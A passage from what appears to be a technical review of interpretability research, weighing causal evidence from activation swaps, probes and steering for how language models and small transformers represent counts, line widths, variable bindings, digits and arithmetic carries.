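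The evidence is strong, however, for the version with different tokens. The swaps worked on pairs not used to train DAS, their predicted outputs often differed from the outputs of both runs, and an alternative program did worse.

### Replacing the whole state

Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on the task, to over 99% accuracy. To test whether these models carry a running count, they replaced the entire activation after the first layer at the current token of one sequence (the base) with one from another (the source). If the model keeps its progress in that activation, it should continue as the source sequence would. If it continues with the base sequence, it must get the count from somewhere else.

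The transformers kept to the base sequence 96.4% of the time, and 94.9% of the time when meaningless tokens were scattered among the objects, which stopped a token's position from revealing the count.

A full replacement that has no effect is stronger evidence against a stored counter than a failed DAS search. A search can fail because the researchers chose too few dimensions or stopped training too soon. A full replacement changes the contents of every subspace at once, so if it has no effect, later steps don't depend on a count in that activation. It also requires no fitting, so it makes sense to run it before the search.

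The test covers only the place where the researchers apply it. This is a small limitation in a two-layer transformer, because the second layer's output can't reach other tokens, but a deeper model has many more places to check.

The architecture of these transformers also prevents them from keeping a running count. Adding 1 to the count at one token requires the count from the previous token, which attention can fetch only from the layer below. Each update therefore takes one attention layer, so two layers can't count to 20 in this way. A language model can get around the limit by writing intermediate results as text and reading them back. A Collatz loop length doesn't need these repeated updates, since the encoder could compute it once from the digits and then keep it.

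The transformers instead go back over the input at every step. Grant and colleagues worked out how this could happen in a one-layer model with no information about position. Attention adds up a contribution from each earlier token. Contributions from objects and responses have opposite signs, and the model stops when they sum to zero. When the researchers added contributions by hand, the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

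The experiments on two-layer models used DAS to swap the value of a single token, which is +1 for an object and −1 for a response. IIA was 80.0% in the basic task and 93.5% in the version with meaningless tokens. The paper attributes the lower score to models that partly read the answer from token positions. In these experiments, each token's contribution to the total passes the swap test, and the model recomputes the total whenever it is needed.

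### Counting characters in a line

A recomputed total can still be a variable that the model uses, if later layers read it at the token where it appears. The character count mentioned at the start of this reference seems to be an example. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word.

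At each token, attention heads in the first two layers make a new estimate of the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer give an estimate with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers raise it to 0.97.

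To find the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. A linear regression also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own could wrongly suggest that one direction is enough. The representation of the count is approximate, and classification probes are typically off by about five characters.

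The curve matters for how the model compares the count with the line width. If the count c and the width w were each represented by a single number, an attention head would in effect multiply them. The score would then be proportional to c × w, so it would keep rising as either number grew instead of peaking where the two are close.

Suppose instead that the count c and the width w both lie on a circle, at 2° per character, and that the head rotates the count by 10° before comparing them. The score is cos(2w − 2c − 10), in degrees. For a width of 50, the score is 0.34 at a count of 10 and peaks at 1 at a count of 45. For a width of 80, it peaks at a count of 75. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. The current token carries the count, the previous line break carries the width, and the head attends most to the line break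 when the line is nearly full.

The output of one such head is ambiguous because it is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Combining several heads with different offsets resolves the ambiguity. As the number of characters remaining changes, the sum of the heads' outputs traces a curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation. Later, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear threshold can determine whether the word fits.

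The researchers tested the count subspace with two kinds of edits. They first erased it in one early layer and compared the result with that of erasing a random subspace of the same size. Erasing the count subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. This helps rule out general damage, which would have worsened predictions of other tokens too.

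They then changed the count in a sentence that had reached 42 characters, where the model predicted a line break because "aluminum." would not fit. For each new count c, they subtracted the mean activation for the true count and added the mean for c. They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same method worked on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining.

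This edit is a form of steering, but the difference between the two means determines its strength. The model's response also matches the arithmetic, since "aluminum." needs ten characters and should fit once enough space remains. However, the detailed edits cover only one sentence. The edit may also work by changing a count of tokens since the last line break rather than a count of characters, because the two usually rise together and a difference between means shifts both. Swaps between lines with equal numbers of tokens but different numbers of characters would distinguish these explanations.

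Another test changed only the input text. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to computer code. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that inserting it into ordinary prose would disrupt the count. The insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols or separators. Because this test didn't edit activations directly, dormant directions can't explain the result.

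The project also shows how important it is to choose the right variable. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with probes and swaps because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They found the separate variables only after examining features learned without labels.

### The count in open models

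Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes a search for the same structure in open-weight models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and probed every layer for the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² (layer) | Variation of the mean activations in three dimensions |
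|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 (11) | 93.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 (6) | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 (5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 (3) | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 (6) | 78.8% |

The compact, ordered curve therefore appears in more than one company's models. But this isn't yet evidence that the models use it, because the count is slightly easier to decode from the smaller of the two Pythia models, although the larger one predicts nearly twice as many line breaks.

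T-Tech calls the probing correlational and reports no edits. Its documents also all have the same line width, so the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, and a probe for one is equally a probe for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width from 15 to 150 characters.

### Counting down to a target length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, edited an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it for sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always matched the requested length exactly when it was under 11 words.

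To find where the model stores the target length, the experimenters paired a long target with a shorter one. Suppose the target is 12 words in the base prompt and 7 in the source prompt, and the model writes the same first six words for both. The experimenters cut off the base sentence after those six words and copy in the source's activation at the token "-word", which follows the number in the request. If that activation holds the target length, the model should favour "telescope" as the seventh word.

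Copying had a strong effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none in later layers. The model therefore seems to stop reading the length from this token after layer 18.

Three attention heads in layer 18 read from the "-word" token while the model writes. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output is largest just before the target length, whatever that length is.

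The model can also infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, each between backticks, and measured where it predicted a third string would end. The strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters in the base prompt and between 10 and 24 in the source prompt. The researchers replaced only the base activations at the two closing backticks with those from the source. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the source's length, nearly as accurately as when it processed the source prompt.

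This experiment gives better evidence of storage than the full replacement did in Grant and colleagues' transformers. The model could have recounted the base's long strings, but it relied on the information at the closing backticks. It apparently stores the target length once and keeps updating its own position, so the target length is more like a Collatz loop length than a running count is. The stopping point followed the source's length across the whole range, which general disruption would not explain, even though every edit shortened the target.

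The edits replaced whole activations, so they don't establish a low-dimensional subspace. The evidence about geometry is observational. The heads' keys encode the target length along one curve and their queries encode the current position along another, and the two curves line up much as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Keys from explicit requests, random strings and DNA sequences also correspond closely, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97 for the best-matching lengths. An obvious next experiment is to swap a small subspace of these keys.

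The evidence that the mechanism works across tasks is also mostly observational. Dunefsky and colleagues turned the heads' outputs into probes and ran them on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables, and to haikus and runs of coin tosses. The researchers chose these examples by hand from the strongest responses. The examples show where the heads are active, but the researchers used only the sentences and random strings in the edits that tested whether the model needs the stored length.

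### How much of an answer remains

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer when no target length was set. On school mathematics problems, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median. Predicting the total length before the answer began and then counting down gave an error of 44.0, so the activations gain information about the length as the model writes.

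Some of this information is available without the model. When predicting before the first token of the answer, a regression on the prompt's length and words achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median baseline. When tested on other combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on ordinary questions beat that baseline in 29 of 44 cases, while those trained on counting exercises did so in only 2 of 28.

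Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama along the probe's direction. Steering one way in layer 24 shortened the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and steering the other way lengthened it to 283. The effect was erratic in layers 8 and 16. They chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after looking at the results, and they tested no random directions for comparison.

This result passes a much weaker test than the countdown experiments do. Many directions might make the output longer or shorter, for example by changing how much the model explains. A test of the number itself would set the direction to its usual value for 50 remaining tokens and check whether the model stops after about 50. Merzouk and colleagues also say that steering doesn't establish that the model normally uses the estimate.

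In another model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate jumped by about 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, but barely changed at comparable tokens. The jump might only reflect an association between "Wait" and longer answers, since the researchers did not separate the effect of the word from that of the situation in which it appears.

### Names and constants in a small program

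A model that runs code must keep track of which value belongs to which variable name. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on 17-line programs to study this. A shorter program of the same kind would be "a = 4", "b = a", "c = b", followed by a request for c. The answer is 4, found in three steps, from c to b, b to a, and a to 4. The model has 12 layers, 512-dimensional activations and 37.8 million parameters, and it answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

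The researchers first swapped whole activations between programs that differed only in the constant at the start of the chain. If the source program begins with "a = 7", a successful swap changes the answer from 4 to 7. Swaps at the right-hand side of each successive line worked in later layers, mostly between layers 6 and 9. The model seems to pass the number along the chain one assignment at a time.

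However, the model doesn't always follow the chain. Early in training it learned to answer with the constant on the first line, and the finished model still does so on programs where that constant is the right answer. In those programs, the first layer often sends the constant straight to the final token. A causal graph that follows the chain therefore describes only some inputs.

To find subspaces, Wu and colleagues used programs that the shortcut can't solve. They took the 256 directions along which activations varied most, then trained sparse classifiers to pick the ones most useful for predicting the constant or the name. This left 10 directions for constants and 26 for names. Swapping activations along only these directions succeeded 92.17% of the time for constants and 87.08% for names.

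These scores are high for directions that were not trained on the outcomes of swaps. Without that training, the search had less opportunity than DAS to exploit dormant directions. A constant can take ten values, and the target is always a new number, so an edit with no effect fails. But the main text gives no success rate for random sets of 10 or 26 directions. The subspaces also have as many dimensions as there are digits or letters, so they are small compared with 512 dimensions but not compact for the information they hold.

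More seriously, the programs in a constant-swapping pair differ only in the constant. Swapping the whole activation in the right place also gives the source's answer, so the 92% result shows that the subspace carries enough information, but not that it carries nothing else. To test whether it does, the base and source should differ in both name and constant. Swapping either one should then leave the other unchanged.

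### Checking an edit against an exact answer

A program's current state can be harder to identify than its variables, because several states may produce the same symbol. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) describes tests on two-layer transformers that predict sequences from a random process with four hidden states. Each state gives known probabilities for the next symbol, so researchers can score the model's predictions after an edit against the full correct distribution.

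The edit replaces a whole activation with the average for one state. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the correct ones, which is 0 when they match. When the symbols gave fairly clear evidence of the state, inserting the average for the right state lowered the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, and inserting one for a wrong state raised it to 0.938. The effect therefore depended on which state's average was inserted, but even the right average left the predictions some way from the correct ones.

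By contrast, a purely descriptive test did not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. The test grouped the activations into four clusters and recorded how often one cluster followed another. It recovered the process's transitions almost equally well in both networks, with divergences of 0.114 and 0.120. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols were more ambiguous, but when they were very ambiguous, neither network did better than chance.

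### Lists in a code-execution task

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, moved from small networks to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. In their code task, a short Python program defines two functions and two lists of letters, x and y. The model must predict what one function returns when given one of the lists, so it has to link each name to the right definition. GPT-OSS-20b is correct more than 96% of the time.

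Instead of searching for one subspace per variable, McCoy and colleagues fit a formula to the activations. It describes an input as a set of values, each in a role such as "first letter of x". If fᵢ is the vector for a value and rᵢ is the vector for its role, the predicted activation is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties a value to its role. W is a learned matrix and b is a learned constant vector. The researchers fit the formula separately in each layer, replace the model's activations for the input with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

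The formula also specifies how to edit a value. If x is the list Q, M, Z, changing its first letter to V means adding W((f_V − f_Q) ⊗ r), where r is the role "first letter of x". A function that reverses x should then return Z, M, V. For any one role, the encodings of the 26 possible letters differ along at most 25 dimensions at each token and layer. McCoy and colleagues report that edits based on this structure change GPT-OSS's behaviour in targeted ways. In one example, the edit moves "clever" from a sentence's subject to its object, and the network behaves as if it had read the altered sentence.

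The formula is much more restricted than the flexible alignment maps that fit any algorithm, and it can fail. In small recurrent networks that reverse lists, it reproduced at least 99.98% of answers in each of ten runs when the roles recorded a letter's distance from both ends. It did worse when the roles were based on the neighbouring letters, even though there were 729 of those roles and only 21 of the distance roles. The formula also worked for combinations of value and role that were left out when it was fitted, where a lookup table would fail.

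This evidence is less informative about which variables the model uses. McCoy and colleagues point out that a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one, so a good fit doesn't mean that the model makes every distinction in the formula. In a single program, "first letter of x" and "the letter at this position in the text" refer to the same Q, and the predicted result of replacing it with V is the same under both descriptions. Only programs that move x to a different place in the text can distinguish between them.

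## Evidence on digits, carries and sums

Arithmetic allows strict tests of whether a subspace encodes a variable. If it does, copying its value from one problem into another should produce an answer that researchers can calculate in advance from the copied value and the second problem's numbers. Some small subspaces have passed such tests, but in one published case researchers could decode a carry without being able to control it.

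### An added number in six dimensions

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-8B infers a rule from examples. A prompt contains five pairs, such as "5 → 17" and "40 → 52", followed by a query such as "37 →". To answer 49, the model has to infer that every pair adds k = 12. Across prompts, k ranges from 1 to 30.

For each k and each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the researchers averaged the head's output at the last token over many five-example prompts. They then added some of these averages to the residual stream of a prompt that contained only the query. With the averages for k = 12, "37 →" should give 49 and "58 →" should give 70. A vector that encoded one particular answer instead of k would fail on most queries.

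Hu and colleagues chose the heads by giving each one a weight between 0 and 1 and training the weights to produce correct answers, with a penalty that pushed most of them to zero. This left 33 heads, whose average outputs gave 85% accuracy, compared with 87% when the model had five real examples. They suspected that many of these heads only indicate the format, for instance that the answer should be a number, so they replaced the outputs of 30 heads with averages over all values of k. Accuracy was still 79%, so the other three heads carry most of the information about k.

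Each head outputs 128 numbers. When the researchers applied PCA to a head's 30 averages, one for each k, six directions captured 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six directions in each of the three heads gave 76% accuracy. Because 30 averages can vary along at most 29 directions, the reduction is smaller than a drop from 128 to six suggests, but six is still well below 29.

In the most influential head, combinations of the six directions vary with k as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value at k = 3, 13 and 23, so it carries information only about the units digit. The same is true of periods 2 and 5, which divide 10. The four directions with these periods should therefore encode the units digit of k, and the other two should encode its rough size. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four units directions, the model usually got the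 units digit of the answer right, even when the answer as a whole was wrong. When they removed those four directions, nearly all the wrong answers came from errors in the units digit.

The edits are good evidence that these subspaces hold k, because the predicted answer changed with the query. The three heads also matter in ordinary five-example prompts, where replacing their outputs with overall averages cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three other selected heads had almost no effect. But the remaining 43% suggests that information about k can also reach the output by other routes. The researchers tested the division into units and size by keeping or deleting directions. A swap would be a stricter test: copying the units part from a run with k = 27 into a run with k = 12 should make the model add 17.

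### Months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles, and that small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) use circular codes to compute it. Llama might therefore go halfway round a circle of months from August to February, or it might convert August to 8, calculate 8 + 6 = 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answer, so only the intermediate step can distinguish them.

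The model's errors fit ordinary addition better than rotation around a circle. It was always right when the sum was at most 12, but right only 55% of the time when the answer wrapped past December. Rotation alone would not explain this difference, because a circle has no special starting point.

Feucht and colleagues used DAS at the last token of the prompt to find subspaces for the starting value, the number added and the result. For example, if the base prompt asks for two months after April and the source prompt asks for six months after October, replacing the base's starting month with the source's should give December. The table shows IIA on held-out pairs in layer 18, measured just before the MLP block for the first two variables and just after it for the result.

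| Task | Starting value | Number added | Result | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% | 8 |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 8 |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 14–16 |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% | 15–16 |

After the MLP block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that this block combines the inputs. The best dimension was usually the largest the researchers tried, so these sizes are sufficient but not necessarily minimal.

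These scores do not show which algorithm the model uses, because a subspace holding 14 and one holding "February" would both pass the swap test for the result. To distinguish them, the researchers copied the result from a month question into a plain addition prompt, using the combined result subspaces of the two tasks. If the result is copied from "six months after August", the model should write 14 if it uses ordinary addition and 2 if it adds modulo 12.

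The model wrote the full sum in over 60% of cases and never wrote a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both correspond to September. The 60% includes cases where the output was exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because sums of months never need one. Copying in the other direction also worked. For example, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt made the model answer February. At layer 18, this succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three cyclic tasks, and on the months task it was about as accurate as the unedited model.

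The swaps also helped locate Llama's errors. "Twenty months after October" should give 10 + 20 = 30, which converts to June. When the researchers copied activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into an addition prompt, Llama produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

The weekday results are less tidy. The resulting numbers were four higher than expected if Monday is 1, so the researchers counted Monday as 5 when they copied sums into weekday questions. They used a different numbering in their steering experiments and say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

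They also found 28 neurons in the MLP block, about 0.2% of its total, that write strongly to the result subspace for addition. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of the block instead lowered it to 86%. The neurons form groups that each work with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Goodfire's account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, illustrates this with 6 + 8. The group with period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, while the group with period 10 adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which leaves a remainder of 4. These remainders, combined with those for longer periods, identify 14.

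The causal evidence is weaker for the circles than for the sum. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for each period on plain addition, then used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked on average, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius, and results for individual prompts were noisy. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The researchers studied only one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

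### A part that controls the following digit

When a model writes numbers one digit at a time, an edit may affect digits the model has not yet written. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, found this in Gemma4-12B-it. They presented additions and subtractions with answers up to 99 as text and as images, and used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for each combination of operation and format. The subspaces are in layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the model starts writing. Replacing the values in a subspace with those from another problem made the model write that problem's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

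That result alone would fit a trivial graph that stores only the answer. Juan and colleagues learned more by splitting their subspace into a readout part and a latent part. A model's final step scores each possible digit by comparing the activation with a vector for that digit, and the differences among the ten vectors span nine dimensions. The readout part consists of the nine directions in the subspace that align best with these differences, and the latent part consists of the remaining 13. The latent part does not directly affect which digit the final step chooses.

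Swapping only the readout part gave the source's first digit a probability of 94.7%, compared with 14.0% when only the latent part was swapped. Swapping only the latent part produced the source's full answer in 3.2% to 6.4% of cases, while swapping both parts produced it in 79.9%.

The researchers then took the two parts from different sources whose answers share a first digit, such as 52 and 57:

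| Readout part | Latent part | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| From 52 | From 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| From 52 | From 57 | 57 in 69.2%, 52 in 3.7% |
| From 52 | From an unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% |

A test of only the next token would have missed the latent part's role. The model wrote 5 first with a probability of about 96% whether the latent part came from 52 or 57, so the latent part would have looked almost inert and the readout part would have looked like the whole representation of the number. Scoring the full answer is still not enough if researchers swap the latent part alone, because the first digit will usually be wrong. The latent part's role appears only when the readout part supplies a suitable first digit and the model continues writing.

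To isolate the second step, Juan and colleagues supplied the shared first digit themselves and made no further edits. The second digit of the latent source became the model's top choice in 77.6% of cases. The signal travels to the second step through attention. At that step, the edit had little effect on the digit-choosing directions in layer 44 but a clear effect in layer 45.

Juan and colleagues conclude that the latent part holds the complete number. They used it to identify the number among 20 candidates with 75.5% accuracy, testing on numbers they had left out when fitting the maps between conditions. However, the edits establish only that the latent part controls the second digit. When the sources were numbers such as 52 and 67, the model wrote the hybrid (here 57) in 51.6% of cases. This would happen whether the latent part held all of 67 or only the 7. Tests with longer answers could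 distinguish these possibilities by showing whether one edit also controls the third digit.

The four subspaces do not span the same directions. A subspace fitted on text recovered only part of the effect on images, and vice versa. When a subspace was reused for the same operation in another format, it recovered 53.2% of the effect on average, compared with 91.4% after the researchers rotated and rescaled the swapped difference. A subspace can therefore fail to transfer to a new input format even if the variable is still present in a similar form. The circular directions also mattered less in Gemma4-12B-it than in Llama-3.1-8B. The 11 directions most closely aligned with them recovered 23% of the subspace's effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama.

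### Digits that change without their carries

Llama 3 writes a three-digit number as a single token, so it has to determine all three digits at once. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to one digit position. They then replaced those neurons' activations in one problem (the base) with their activations from another (the source). If the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773, replacing the units activations should give 573, which is neither problem's answer. In Llama 3 8B, on additions without carries, the intervention changed the model's answer to the predicted hybrid in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

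The neurons assigned to the digit positions make up about 60% of each layer's MLP neurons on average, so they are not a compact code. The swaps can still test what the units neurons hold. Suppose the source is 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 = 12 creates a carry. If the units neurons hold the sum 12, copying their activations into 347 + 231 should give 582. If they hold only the digit to be written, 2, the result should be 572. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the carry seems to depend on something outside these neurons.

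Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. Before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, many neurons responded to the hundreds digit and, in a few layers, to the tens digit, but none passed the threshold for the units digit. This suggests Gemma 2 prepares only one digit beyond the current one. If Gemma 4 does the same, the latent part in Juan and colleagues' study may hold only the next digit, not the full number.

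### A carry in a small multiplication model

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. With a space token between digits, the best of three models got 89% of answers exactly right, while the only model trained without spaces got 1%. The spaces may help by giving the model positions where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one.

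In long multiplication, each column of the answer has a sum S of digit products and receives a carry c from the column to its right. The model must write the last digit of S + c. If S = 47 and c = 10, the total is 57 and the digit is 7. If c = 5 instead, the total is 52 and the digit is 2. Carries in these problems can be as high as 30.

At the space before a middle digit, the activations lie around a ring, and after the fourth of six blocks their order follows the carry. By the last block, they are grouped by the digit to be written. To test whether the model uses these activations, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the whole activation at that space with one from a problem with a different carry and, where possible, the same column sum. When they did this after the third, fourth and fifth blocks, the digit in one middle column changed as predicted in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases, respectively.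 Replacing activations at other positions after the same blocks had almost no effect.

When the source and target have the same column sum S, the swap can't show whether the activation holds the carry c, the total S + c or the final digit, because transferring any of them would produce the source's digit. The researchers point out the ambiguity between the carry and the total. A source with S = 43 and c = 5 would help resolve it. Copying its activation into the problem with S = 47 should produce a 2 if the edit transfers only the carry, but an 8 if it transfers the total or the digit.

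The ring suggests a low-dimensional code for the carry, but the researchers did not swap the ring separately from the rest of the activation. Their evidence for this code is therefore only observational, though they have good causal evidence about where the model prepares a digit.

The carry's location also varies between columns. For the next column to the left, replacing the activation at the column's own space had no effect until after the fifth block, where it worked in only 15% of cases. Replacing the activation at the neighbouring space worked in 36% to 39% of cases in the two preceding blocks. The model seems to compute that carry at one position and move it to another, so a search at the expected position could miss it.

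### A carry that swaps could not change

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it solved addition problems in writing. Dalton compared an early version, trained to imitate example answers, with the final version, which was also trained on preferences and on problems with checkable answers. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the carry entering a column with an average accuracy of 71% in the early version and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Setting the activation along the probe's direction to its mean for the opposite carry had no more effect than equally large edits along random directions.

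Dalton then trained Boundless DAS on pairs of four-digit additions with opposite carries into one column. Changing that carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer, so an edit with no effect scores zero. Although the carry is only ever 0 or 1, the search selected 2,137 of 4,096 dimensions in the early version and 2,102 in the final one. On 64 held-out pairs, the swaps produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in the early version and 12.5% in the final one. In the early version, all the digits that should have stayed the same did so in only 62.5% of cases.

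Replacing whole activations did no better. Dalton tried every boundary between layers and spans of up to eight tokens on a small development set, then tested the best configuration on 64 new pairs, where it never produced the full predicted answer. A non-linear code could explain why DAS failed at one location, but not why replacing the whole activation there also failed. More likely, the model gets the carry from somewhere else or does not use a separate carry at all.

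### Why the carry results differ

One obvious difference is that Olmo-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the multiplication model. But Feucht and colleagues controlled sums in an 8-billion-parameter model using at most 16 dimensions per task, so size alone does not prevent a model from encoding a variable in few dimensions.

Training may matter more. Satariyan and colleagues chose training problems so that answers with many carries were well represented, and their model had no other task. A general language model is trained on arithmetic mixed with other text and may learn several partial methods. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a language model on problems with many carries and run the same swaps before and after.

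Output format also differs. Satariyan and colleagues did not let their model write out its reasoning, because the carries would then have appeared in the text, but Olmo-3 did write out its reasoning. If Olmo-3 has already written "carry the 1", it can read the carry from those words, and changing activations elsewhere may have no effect. Dalton found some support for this by blocking attention to parts of the written reasoning. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed the model's later predictions more than blocking random statements did.

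The tests also differed in strictness. Satariyan and colleagues replaced a whole activation, scored one digit, and chose sources so that copying the digit itself would count as a success. Dalton counted a success only if the complete answer changed in exactly one place. The gap between 84% and 12.5% therefore exaggerates the difference between the models.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. In their benchmark, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS scored at most 65% on the carry in Llama and no better than chance in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues attribute this difference to tokenization, since only Llama's tokenizer encodes a multi-digit number as one token.

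Feucht and colleagues' results from the same Llama model favour the first explanation, because DAS reached 96.6% for the total. The comparison is imperfect because the total is also the answer in plain addition, but in the month questions it is an intermediate step. A model that adds on circles doesn't need a carry. It can use a circle with period 100 to add 17 and 25 directly to get 42, and one with period 10 to make the final 2 more precise. A probe could still read the carry because the input digits determine it.

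If a search for k′ in the base-27 Collatz model failed, the same explanation could apply. The model might halve the apex until it is odd without storing a count, so researchers would also need to look for the partly halved numbers.
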